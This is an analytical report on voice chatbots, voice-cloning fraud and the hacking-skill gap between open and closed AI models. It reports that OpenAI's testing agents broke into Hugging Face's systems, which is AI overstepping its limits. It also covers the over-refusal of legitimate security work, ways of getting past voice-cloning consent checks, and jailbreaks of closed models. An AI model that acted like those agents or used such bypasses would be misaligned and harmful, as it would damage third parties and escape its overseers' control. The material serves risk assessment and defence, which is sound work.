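In the trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

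The trial found no clear evidence that voice users showed more emotional signs than text users. Phang and colleagues therefore suggest that people looking for emotional conversation tend to choose voice. They needed both halves of the research to reach this conclusion.

The effects on well-being were small and harder to interpret. The first two columns below compare each voice with text for people who spent the same time on ChatGPT, and the third gives the association with longer daily use. The figures are regression coefficients, and negative numbers are better. Participants rated loneliness from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence from 1 to 5.

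| Outcome | Neutral voice | Engaging voice | Longer daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

The advantage of voice faded with longer use. Among people who talked longest each day, those with the neutral voice socialised less with other people and had more problematic use than text users did.

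Comparing people who spent equal time may also make voice look less harmful than it is. Participants with text averaged 4.35 minutes a day, those with the neutral voice 5.56 and those with the engaging voice 6.16. If longer use is harmful, voice causes some of that harm by keeping people talking, and the comparison leaves that part out. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT, so lonelier people may simply have used it for longer. Participants who socialised less at the start did use it slightly more.

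Fang and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, so they cannot tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year explains the overall falls in loneliness and socialising during the study. Participants also used the chatbot for little more than the required five minutes on average, which makes the trial a weak test of what happens to the heaviest users, the group there is most reason to worry about.

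A university could run a similar trial with Moshi on its own server and record every conversation with the participants' consent. It could not obtain the 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Phang and colleagues published the instructions for their classifiers, so others can apply them to their own data, but outsiders have to trust the counts from ChatGPT. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the conversations, but it means that only the company, which has a commercial interest in heavy use, can check how many people depend on its product.

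OpenAI's later tests of GPT-Live show why providers' records matter. OpenAI built two sets of difficult prompts, one from audio that users had agreed to share and one from synthetic speech. On synthetic prompts about emotional reliance, the share of safe responses rose from 0.72 for the old model to 0.91 for GPT-Live-1. On prompts from real users, it fell from 0.88 to 0.82, which was not a statistically significant change. An outside researcher could have made the synthetic test and would have reported a clear improvement, but only OpenAI had the recordings for the test with real users' audio, which didn't show one.

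### Finding a flaw and repairing it

Nishi could study Moshi's unprompted speech, publish the cause and release code for a remedy without asking Kyutai or NVIDIA. But the remedy helps only people who hear about it, install it and can run a second copy of the model.

The provider of a closed model can add a safeguard for all users at once, as OpenAI could with GPT-4o's voice classifier. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), the company also added watermarks to supported GPT-Live audio by 31 July, 23 days after launch, whereas Kyutai cannot add them to the copies of Moshi already in use. However, a provider can also fix a fault without announcing it, or leave it unfixed, and outsiders may never learn that it existed. The public knows about GPT-4o's imitations because OpenAI chose to report them.

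Open weights are more useful for addressing faults that outsiders can reproduce in a laboratory, while a hosted service is more useful for faults that appear only among large numbers of users or need a quick repair. Emotional reliance on a voice model is in the second group, so a developer that releases the weights of a companion model loses its best way to notice that some users are becoming dependent on it.

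Deeper access for vetted auditors could combine some of these advantages, and some of this access already exists. OpenAI let internal and external testers try GPT-Live without the surrounding safeguards. Similar access to GPT-4o would let an auditor measure how often the model imitates users before the classifier intervenes. But METR and Apollo Research, the outside organisations whose formal assessments OpenAI published with GPT-4o, examined its abilities in text, not its voice.

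An auditor could do some checks without the weights. Nishi's experiment required next-token probabilities and a way to copy the model's state, both of which a provider could offer through a restricted interface. For usage records, an auditor could choose the classifiers and the sample, and the provider could run the classifiers and return only totals. Such an arrangement would be much more valuable if the auditor could publish the results without the provider's approval, since the provider could otherwise hide an embarrassing fault.

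Developers of open-weight models could offer supervised access to their training data in the same way. Kyutai already has software that recognises repeated recordings by their acoustic signatures. The company could let people submit a recording to check whether it was used to train Moshi, without publishing the 7 million hours of audio. The search would find only copies of that recording, so speakers would have to submit each of their recordings separately.

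## Fraud records and tests of voice-cloning services

Measuring how often people misuse voice models requires records of real crimes, because laboratory tests show only what the models can do. Two US agencies publish large collections of fraud reports, but neither gives a separate total for cloned voices or breaks the reports down by the software the fraudsters used. Their figures therefore do not show whether the fraud involved open-weight models or hosted services.

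### What the FBI counts as AI-related

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports from the public through a website. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses for the year. The centre labelled 22,364 complaints (about 2.2%) "AI related", and these accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses.

The label means only that the reported information mentions artificial intelligence. A victim describes what happened, and an analyst may then review the complaint, assign a crime type and adjust the loss. Nobody has to establish that the fraudster used AI. A complaint about a fake fund that promised to trade shares with AI could get the label even if the fraudster wrote every message by hand. If a woman sends money to a caller using a clone of her son's voice and never suspects a clone, she has no reason to mention AI, so her complaint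 probably won't get the label.

The table compares AI-related complaints with all complaints for five kinds of fraud. In business email compromise, criminals pose as a manager or supplier to divert a payment.

| Type of fraud | All complaints | AI-related complaints | All losses | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | $8,649 million | $632 million |
| Technical support | 47,794 | 574 | $2,135 million | $19 million |
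| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | $798 million | $7 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | $3,047 million | $30 million |
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | 626 | $929 million | $19 million |

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses. The FBI describes fraudsters who use AI to write thousands of different conversations, or to make videos in which a celebrity recommends an investment. Losses from all investment fraud were more than $8 billion, and the FBI concludes from the gap that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap could also exist because most investment fraud involves no AI.

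The category closest to voice cloning is "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing over $5 million to them, about 0.6% of the AI-related total. The FBI describes voice cloning as the method but does not say how many callers used it, and some may have just put on a voice. Scammers also use cloned voices in other categories, for example to pose as a manager and request a wire transfer, so losses to cloned voices could be higher or lower than $5 million.

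The breakdown is also incomplete, because the crime types listed for AI-related complaints account for only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints, leaving out about 40%. There is no earlier figure for comparison, since this was the first year in which the FBI reported AI-related losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Nobody can use these records to check whether fraud rose after a particular voice model came out.

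A better reporting form would help only up to a point, because victims can't reliably tell whether a voice was cloned. In the listening experiments, people could hardly tell cloned voices from real ones. A frightened grandfather may also insist that he heard his granddaughter when the caller was a stranger crying over a bad line.

### What the FTC counts as an impostor scam

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, announced in June that people had reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020 (FTC, 2026). This figure is larger but bears even less directly on voice cloning, because it covers scams by anyone who pretends to be a trusted person or organisation, whether by text message, telephone, email or social media.

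Business impostors took nearly $1 billion of this and government impostors about $920 million. Many of these frauds do not need voice cloning. Some of the most costly begin with a fake security alert from a bank, and the fraudster then persuades the customer to move money to "protect" it. The customer has never met the bank's staff, so the fraudster can use any calm, professional voice, including a human one or a preset from a commercial service.

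Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. The FTC received more than a million reports of impostor scams in 2025. Reports about government impostors rose by 40%, but reported losses to them grew by only about 17%. In its consumer alert, the FTC (2026) attributed part of the rise in reports to messages about unpaid road tolls, which many people received as texts.

The totals also depend on who submits reports. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, the FTC's database draws on nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025) announced a project to collect reports from courts and said that 44 sources in 34 states now supplied reports about toll scams. A count can therefore rise because the FTC has added sources. Since agencies share reports, adding the FTC's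 total to the FBI's might count some frauds twice.

Most fraud is never reported. The FTC has estimated that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, roughly 15 times what they reported. If losses from distress scams were under-reported to the same degree, the $5 million reported to the FBI would mean actual losses of about $75 million. This is a guess, because it applies the FTC's highest estimate for all fraud to one kind of scam.

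Neither agency's total shows how many frauds would have happened without a release, a number required by the added-harm formula. The FTC doesn't intervene in individual complaints, so a report can enter its database without anyone examining a recording of the call.

### Six hosted products and one employee's voice

Fraud records don't show which tools criminals use, but testers can find out which tools would let them clone a voice without permission. In March 2025, the US non-profit Consumer Reports published a test of six hosted voice-cloning products, from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

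The testers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify asked them only to tick a box or make a similar statement confirming that they had the right to use the voice. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that the audio was publicly accessible and that these four products had no technical means of checking the speaker's consent.

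Of the other two products, Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, but the testers got past this by playing existing audio from a computer, according to NBC Miami. Descript required the speaker to record a particular consent statement. NBC Miami considered this hard to fake except with a clone from another service, while IT Brew reported that it could easily be bypassed. Both accounts can be right, because a fraudster could have made a clone with one of the four products with the weakest safeguards and used it to read Descript's statement.

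Claburn reported in *The Register* that Descript, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify required only a name and an email address to open an account, about as little as the login page for Pocket TTS requires. A fraudster in March 2025 therefore did not need an open-weight model to avoid a consent check, which weakens the claim that publishing a voice-cloning model gives criminals something they could not otherwise get.

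Hosted services could still monitor their customers and close accounts, but the test did not measure whether they did so often enough to deter fraud. To find out, the testers would have had to behave like fraudsters for some time. The study was also small. It relied partly on information from the companies themselves, some of which did not respond, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*.

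An earlier test reached a similar conclusion about public figures. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British-American non-profit, tried six popular cloning tools on the voices of eight politicians and called such tools "wide-open to abuse in elections". A provider can block the voices of well-known politicians by comparing each new sample with a stored list. It can't keep such a list for all private individuals, so protecting them requires a check that works for any voice.

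Consumer Reports called on companies to add a technical way of confirming consent, but the study's author conceded in Claburn's article that open-source cloning software complicates this. If every hosted service adopted a strict check, some of the people turned away could move to a downloaded model, so an open release would add more to the risk of misuse as hosted services became stricter.

### A check that compares two recordings

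xAI, the company behind the Grok models, introduced a stricter check in 2026. xAI's *Custom Voices* describes two stages. The customer first reads a verification phrase aloud, and a speech recogniser transcribes it in real time to confirm that the words are right. The customer also records about a minute of natural speech. Software then computes a speaker embedding for each recording and compares the two to confirm that they came from the same person.

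The two stages stop different attempts. If a fraudster plays an interview with an actress, the recogniser will reject it because she doesn't say the phrase. If he reads the phrase himself and then plays the interview, the embeddings will differ. These checks would have stopped the method that Consumer Reports used on the four weakest products. They would also stop someone from playing the same audio from a computer, as the testers did with Resemble AI.

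xAI claims that a customer cannot clone a voice from an existing recording or clone another person's voice. That is too strong for the method it describes. A fraudster with an open-weight cloner could make it read the phrase in the actress's voice. The transcript would then be correct, and the embeddings might well match, because a good cloner produces speech whose embedding is close to the original. xAI doesn't mention a test for synthetic speech. An impersonator with a similar voice might also pass, depending on how close a match the software demands, but a stricter limit would reject more honest customers who have a cold or a poor microphone.

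Someone who uses an open-weight cloner to pass a hosted service's consent check already has a clone of the voice, so the hosted service adds only better quality or an easier way to connect the voice to a conversational agent. Open-weight cloners therefore weaken these checks mainly for people who no longer need the hosted service to commit fraud.

A host can also learn from failed attempts, whereas nobody counts them when the model runs on a home computer. Suppose a forged phrase gets through 5% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the host locks the account after three failures, the chance falls to about 14%. The fraudster can open new accounts, but each one takes time and leaves more traces.

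Business customers may be able to bypass the check. xAI says that every custom voice goes through both stages, but its developer documentation, also titled *Custom Voices*, describes a separate route for customers with an enterprise contract. As of 1 May 2026, these customers could create a voice by uploading an audio file of up to two minutes. The file was the only required item, and the documentation listed no field for a verification phrase. xAI may vet these customers in other ways, such as through their contracts, but the software alone would not stop a business from uploading somebody else's voice.

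OpenAI uses a similar check and also requires customers to go through its sales team. Approval by a person takes longer, but the team can ask what the customer wants the voice for, which a comparison of voices cannot show.

Consent checks do not stop people from committing fraud in their own voice, or protect speakers who agree to one use of a clone that is then put to another. The customer can delete a cloned voice, after which requests for it will fail. In xAI's system, deletion also removes the underlying recording. Unless the company keeps a separate record, a fraudster could destroy evidence by deleting the voice before anyone complains.

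Developers can build the same kind of check into software for open models. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes a "voice consent gate", which allows cloning only after the speaker has explicitly consented. The gate could help an honest company that runs an open-weight cloner for its customers, but someone who runs the model at home can leave it out, just as they can leave out a watermark.

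### When the tool is known

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received an automated call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the state's primary. The security company Pindrop linked the audio to ElevenLabs, a hosted service, which suspended the account responsible. US regulators later imposed a $6 million fine over the call.

ElevenLabs could stop that account from making another recording, but voters had already heard this one. Fourteen months after the call, the Consumer Reports testers still got a clone from ElevenLabs by ticking a box. They used an employee's voice, so their test could not show whether the company had blocked the cloning of politicians' voices.

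The FBI's warnings about a different campaign contain much less information about the tool. In May 2025, the bureau warned that criminals were impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. It issued a second warning in December, titled "Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign". The FBI's annual report does not name any software used in the campaign. If the criminals used a hosted service, its provider could search its records and close their accounts, which the developer of an open-weight model could not do.

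VibeVoice's withdrawal has the opposite gap, since the model is known but Microsoft did not identify an incident or a victim.

### Why known cases may mislead

A provider can connect a suspicious recording with a customer by searching its logs for the words in the recording, comparing the sound with stored fingerprints of everything it has generated, or looking for its own watermark. The customer's account may then lead to a name, a payment card or an internet address, although a careful criminal will have falsified some of these.

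Investigators may be able to tell from acoustic traces in a recording which open-weight model produced it, but not who used the model. Kyutai has contact details for people who downloaded Pocket TTS through its login page. That list would be little help in finding a suspect, because the model is downloaded tens of thousands of times a month and the list omits everyone who used a mirror.

Cases in which investigators identify the tool may therefore overrepresent hosted services. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 calls with cloned voices, half with hosted services and half with open-weight models. Investigators identify the tool in 20% of the hosted cases (100) and 2% of the open-weight cases (10). Open-weight models then make up about 9% of the identified cases, even though fraudsters used them for half of the calls.

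The general relationship is easiest to write in odds. If *s* is the true share of open models and *x* their share among identified cases, then

*s* / (1 − *s*) = [*x* / (1 − *x*)] × (*q*ₕ / *q*ₒ)

where *q*ₕ and *q*ₒ are the chances of identifying a hosted and an open tool. In the example, the odds among identified cases are 10 to 100, and multiplying by 20%/2% = 10 gives even odds. If investigators were only three times as likely to identify a hosted tool, the same 110 cases would imply that open models accounted for about 23% of the calls. Without the ratio, the number of known cases reveals very little.

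In some investigations, open models may even be easier to identify than closed ones. Anyone can generate thousands of samples with a published model and train a program to recognise its output, while a closed provider may limit how many samples a researcher can collect. Providers also have little commercial reason to announce that a criminal used their product, so some cases they solve internally never become public. These effects make the size of the bias uncertain, but tracing a particular user is still much easier with a hosted service.

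### Data that would measure the open share

The most direct method is to examine a random sample of fraudulent calls instead of the cases that happened to become known. Few people record their calls, but many banks do, so a group of banks could supply recordings from confirmed frauds. An independent laboratory would check them for synthetic speech and compare any it found with samples from known voice models. Hosted providers would search their logs for each clip and report whether they found a match. Recordings that nobody could attribute would be counted separately, because assigning them all to open-weight models would create a new bias.

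The laboratory would also have to measure its own errors by mixing in recordings of known origin. Suppose its method correctly labels 80% of clips from open models but mislabels 10% of clips from hosted services as open. If it labels 31% of the sample as open, the true share *s* satisfies 0.8*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*) = 0.31, so *s* is 30%. With 400 recordings, sampling error alone would give a range of about 24% to 36%. New and fine-tuned models would add uncertainty, because the laboratory would not have tested its method on them.

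A bank sample would still miss private calls in which a fraudster imitates a relative. To help identify these, the FBI and the FTC could ask on their forms whether the victim heard a voice, whether it seemed to belong to somebody they knew, and whether a recording exists. Police could also record which voice software they find on suspects' computers and phones. These records would over-represent criminals who are caught, but they could reveal the use of downloaded models, which doesn't appear in any provider's logs.

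Researchers need a comparison to measure the harm that open models add, because even a perfect count of frauds committed with those models could include frauds that would have happened without them. Kyutai added five languages to Pocket TTS three months after its release, so researchers could compare cloned-voice fraud in those languages with cloned-voice fraud in languages the model does not cover, before and after the change.

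Suppose monthly cases in the added languages rise from 40 to 70, while cases in the other languages rise by 20%, from 50 to 60. At that same rate, the added languages might have had about 48 cases without the release, so the estimate is 22 additional frauds a month. This estimate would be too high if another developer had released a cloner for the same languages at the same time, and too low if fraudsters in those languages had already been using modified copies. The researchers would also need counts of cloned-voice fraud by language, which neither US agency includes in its annual figures.

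## Open and closed frontier models in 2026

Fraud records cannot show how much harm open voice models add. For the largest text models, researchers have measured how many months the best open-weight model is behind the best closed one, which is easier to measure. The lag matters for policy because, as long as only closed models have a dangerous skill, their providers can watch for misuse, and defenders can use the models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same skill without safeguards.

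### The overall gap

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind on this index. For each day, the researchers took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

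The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. By these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release, and the lag grew daily until a better open model appeared.

Epoch AI's main figure, an average lag of four months, rests on a lenient test because the scores are uncertain. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of them. A model that is probably worse can therefore count as having caught up. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap of 8 points also suggests that four months is on the low side, since it is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5,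 which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Epoch AI gives two more reasons why its estimate of the gap may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version and so make the gap look larger than it is.

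The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided that error by running the weights on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a public test of graduate-level science, slightly above Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8. It trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on a public programming test and by 19 points on a private one that CAISI had built. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

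Commercial rankings can make the gap look smaller. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Opus 4.8 scored 56 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 60 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63. Differences in points do not correspond to a fixed number of months, so a three-point difference does not necessarily mean the models are nearly equal.

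### The gap in hacking skill

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models' ability to attack computer systems. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

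The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that typically need more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older.

The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer of them. When an attack stalls, it is also unclear whether the model lacked hacking skill or couldn't follow a long plan.

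Open models were also cheaper. At list prices, one attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and V4-Pro did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models even at its release.

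Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, narrowed the gap. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before the planned release of its weights. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

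The institutes also used ExploitBench, which gives a model a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes it. The model has to write a program that exploits the flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. A model's average score can therefore be only months behind those of closed models even when the model lacks this skill, which matters most.

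Open models may not lack this skill for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a study from 29 October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 used public security fixes for the Firefox browser, which had not yet reached users, to write working exploits. It succeeded against six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The browser and setup differ from those in ExploitBench, so the two results do not measure progress between the models. But an open model can now write working browser exploits in at least some conditions.

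The table collects the measurements.

| Source | Skill | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | The best at each date since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best at each date in 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
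| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, whole attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The British institute found the same four-month gap in hacking, which is useful because a US agency may have reasons to find American models ahead of Chinese ones. The October figure is longer than most earlier ones, but this doesn't prove that the gap has widened, because Epoch AI used a different set of tests. Z.ai's model also looks much stronger on some tests than on others. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5.

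### What a few months' lead is worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar skills become available without the same safeguards. If defenders need longer than the lag to prepare after a closed model comes out, they are exposed for the difference. If they need nine months, for example, a seven-month lag leaves them exposed for two months and a four-month lag for five. Access to the model two months before its general release would help them as much as a lag two months longer.

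One weakness of a policy that relies on this lead is that past lags do not predict future ones. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had observed. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, and AISI warns that this result does not show whether open models will make similar jumps. The next open release could take much longer than four months to catch up, or much less time if its developer has found the same methods.

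The lead also helps only defenders who can use the closed models. *CyberDualEval* (2026) measured how models respond to legitimate and dangerous security requests. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 complied with only 37.6% of the legitimate requests and succeeded at 78.1% of those, so it completed about 29% of all legitimate requests. Refusals can also come late. Claude Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens before the provider's filter stopped it, so a defender could lose hours of work. GPT-6 Astra's refusals almost always came immediately.

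The Firefox study suggests that defenders may need to work faster in any case. Patches usually help defenders, but a published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. If a model can turn the patch into an attack for $1,000, the days between publishing a patch and installing it become dangerous. Software makers can shorten that period, which would also help against attackers using closed models.

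Developers of open models can add some preparation time. On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during the delay. This is a smaller version of the staged release OpenAI tried with GPT-2. Two weeks is enough to test for obvious faults and warn a few companies, but it adds little to a lag of several months.

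### Which requests GLM-5.2 refused

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with both medical and weapons uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. The Next Web also reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 in ability, but the unfinished benchmark can't support that comparison for hacking.

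Whether GLM-5.2 refuses a request seems to depend more on how the request is worded than on what the result could do. CAISI gave it 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, such as sabotage, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench, with up to 300 turns each. An attacker who leaves out the motive can therefore get help without removing any safeguard. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but many more than the US ones.

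The contrast with Claude partly reflects the difference between bare weights and a hosted service. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without any provider's filters, but tested the US models' safeguards with filters on. *CyberDualEval* found that such filters, or an automatic switch to another model, accounted for 5,586 of the closed models' 5,614 refusals (99.5%). The models might have refused some of those requests without the filters, so the figure doesn't show how cautious they would be alone. It does suggest that published or stolen weights would lack most of the protection users encounter in closed models.

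Filters also fail. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of requests, in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies that provide these models can block a jailbreak once they know about it. Z.ai can do the same for GLM-5.2 on its own service, but not on copies that other people run.

### The breach of Hugging Face

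In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts most of the open models discussed here. The agents ran on closed models, and OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills.

The breach is evidence that a model can be unsafe even when its weights stay with the developer. No outsider had downloaded the model or removed its refusals. Keeping the weights private meant OpenAI could monitor its agents and shut them down, but it did not prevent the break-in. If an outsider had run the same agents on a private cluster, nobody else could have monitored them or shut them down, and investigators might never have learned who was responsible.

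According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, which supports the argument that open models help defenders. A company that runs an open model itself can keep details of a breach private and avoid filters that might mistake its defensive work for an attack. *CyberDualEval* shows how often closed services refuse legitimate security work. However, SaferAI criticised GLM-5.2 for the same willingness to handle attack code that made it useful to Hugging Face.

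Neither side can conclude much more from this one case. To show how much GLM-5.2 added to the defence, Hugging Face would have to compare it with what other tools could have done, such as a closed model with special access for security teams. If a company could get such access within hours of an attack, it could give defenders much of the same help without giving it to everyone else. The incident also involved no misuse of an open model, so it cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more from open release.

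### What the parties want

Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. That would be true if defences spread easily, but many organisations install them slowly. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls the claim overstated. He told TechCrunch that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week while a hospital cannot, and that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". His argument is strongest for institutions with few security staff and old equipment, and weaker for a company like Hugging Face, whose engineers can set up a large model during an attack.

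Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this dispute because its business depends on people publishing and downloading models. SaferAI does not appear to sell a competing model, but as an organisation devoted to AI risk, it has its own reasons to stress the dangers.

Anthropic once objected to open-weight models mainly over intellectual property theft but now names safety as its main concern, according to The Next Web. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, writing in his personal newsletter Import AI (2026), took AISI's results to mean that the "lawless openly diffused frontier" is catching up with the models that companies can control. He also wrote that open models sometimes lack closed models' ability to generalise.

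Anthropic would gain from restrictions on open models. For hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 at the developers' advertised prices, though other hosts of GLM-5.2 may charge more or less. That difference gives customers a good reason to switch. Anthropic's safety argument could still be right, and AISI, which sells neither model, shares its concern that no one can reverse an open release. But Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to AISI's measurements than to Anthropic's description of them.

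Z.ai has interests on both sides of the debate because it publishes weights and also runs a hosted service. CAISI reports that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. Investors evidently expect much more from the company, and each strong release supports that expectation. Its warning about GLM-5.3's hacking skill also served to advertise the model, as similar warnings from closed laboratories can. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

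Other companies offer tools that work alongside open models. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, an open-weight filter that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. It protects users only if their operator chooses to install it. Cisco has published Antares, a group of open-weight models that search code for flaws. These models could help defenders whether or not attackers cooperate.

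### American and Chinese policy

In 2024, NTIA declined to recommend restrictions on open models and asked the government to collect evidence on how quickly they catch up with closed ones. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 now provide some of that evidence. The White House has introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risk of certain closed frontier models, but it reportedly does not cover open ones yet.

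This leaves out the models for which a review before release matters most, because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. It could also shorten defenders' preparation time. If a review delays a closed model by two months and defenders can't use it in the meantime, an open model released on its usual schedule will follow it two months sooner. The problem had already arisen in June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 came out while the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

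An American rule for open models would have limited reach, because GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro all come from Chinese companies. The US government could pressure American hosting platforms, but copies would remain available elsewhere. If it restricted only American developers, people who want an open model could use a Chinese one, so the restriction would prevent little misuse. This argument is weaker if an American laboratory is about to release a model clearly more dangerous than any available Chinese one.

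China's president, Xi Jinping, has endorsed open weights while stressing "human control" over AI. Graham Webster of Stanford University notes that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. A Chinese developer can therefore satisfy its regulator without addressing the risks that worry AISI and CAISI. Z.ai's two-week delay shows that a Chinese company will sometimes hold weights back over such risks, but Z.ai itself chose how long to wait.

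### What carries over to voice

Open models' lag in hacking skill is almost no evidence of a similar lag in voice cloning. AISI warns against using its test results to draw conclusions about other abilities, and a voice-cloning model does not need the planning or technical knowledge that those tests measure. Defenders have no comparable time to prepare for voice cloning, because anyone can already download small models, such as Pocket TTS, that are good enough to do it.

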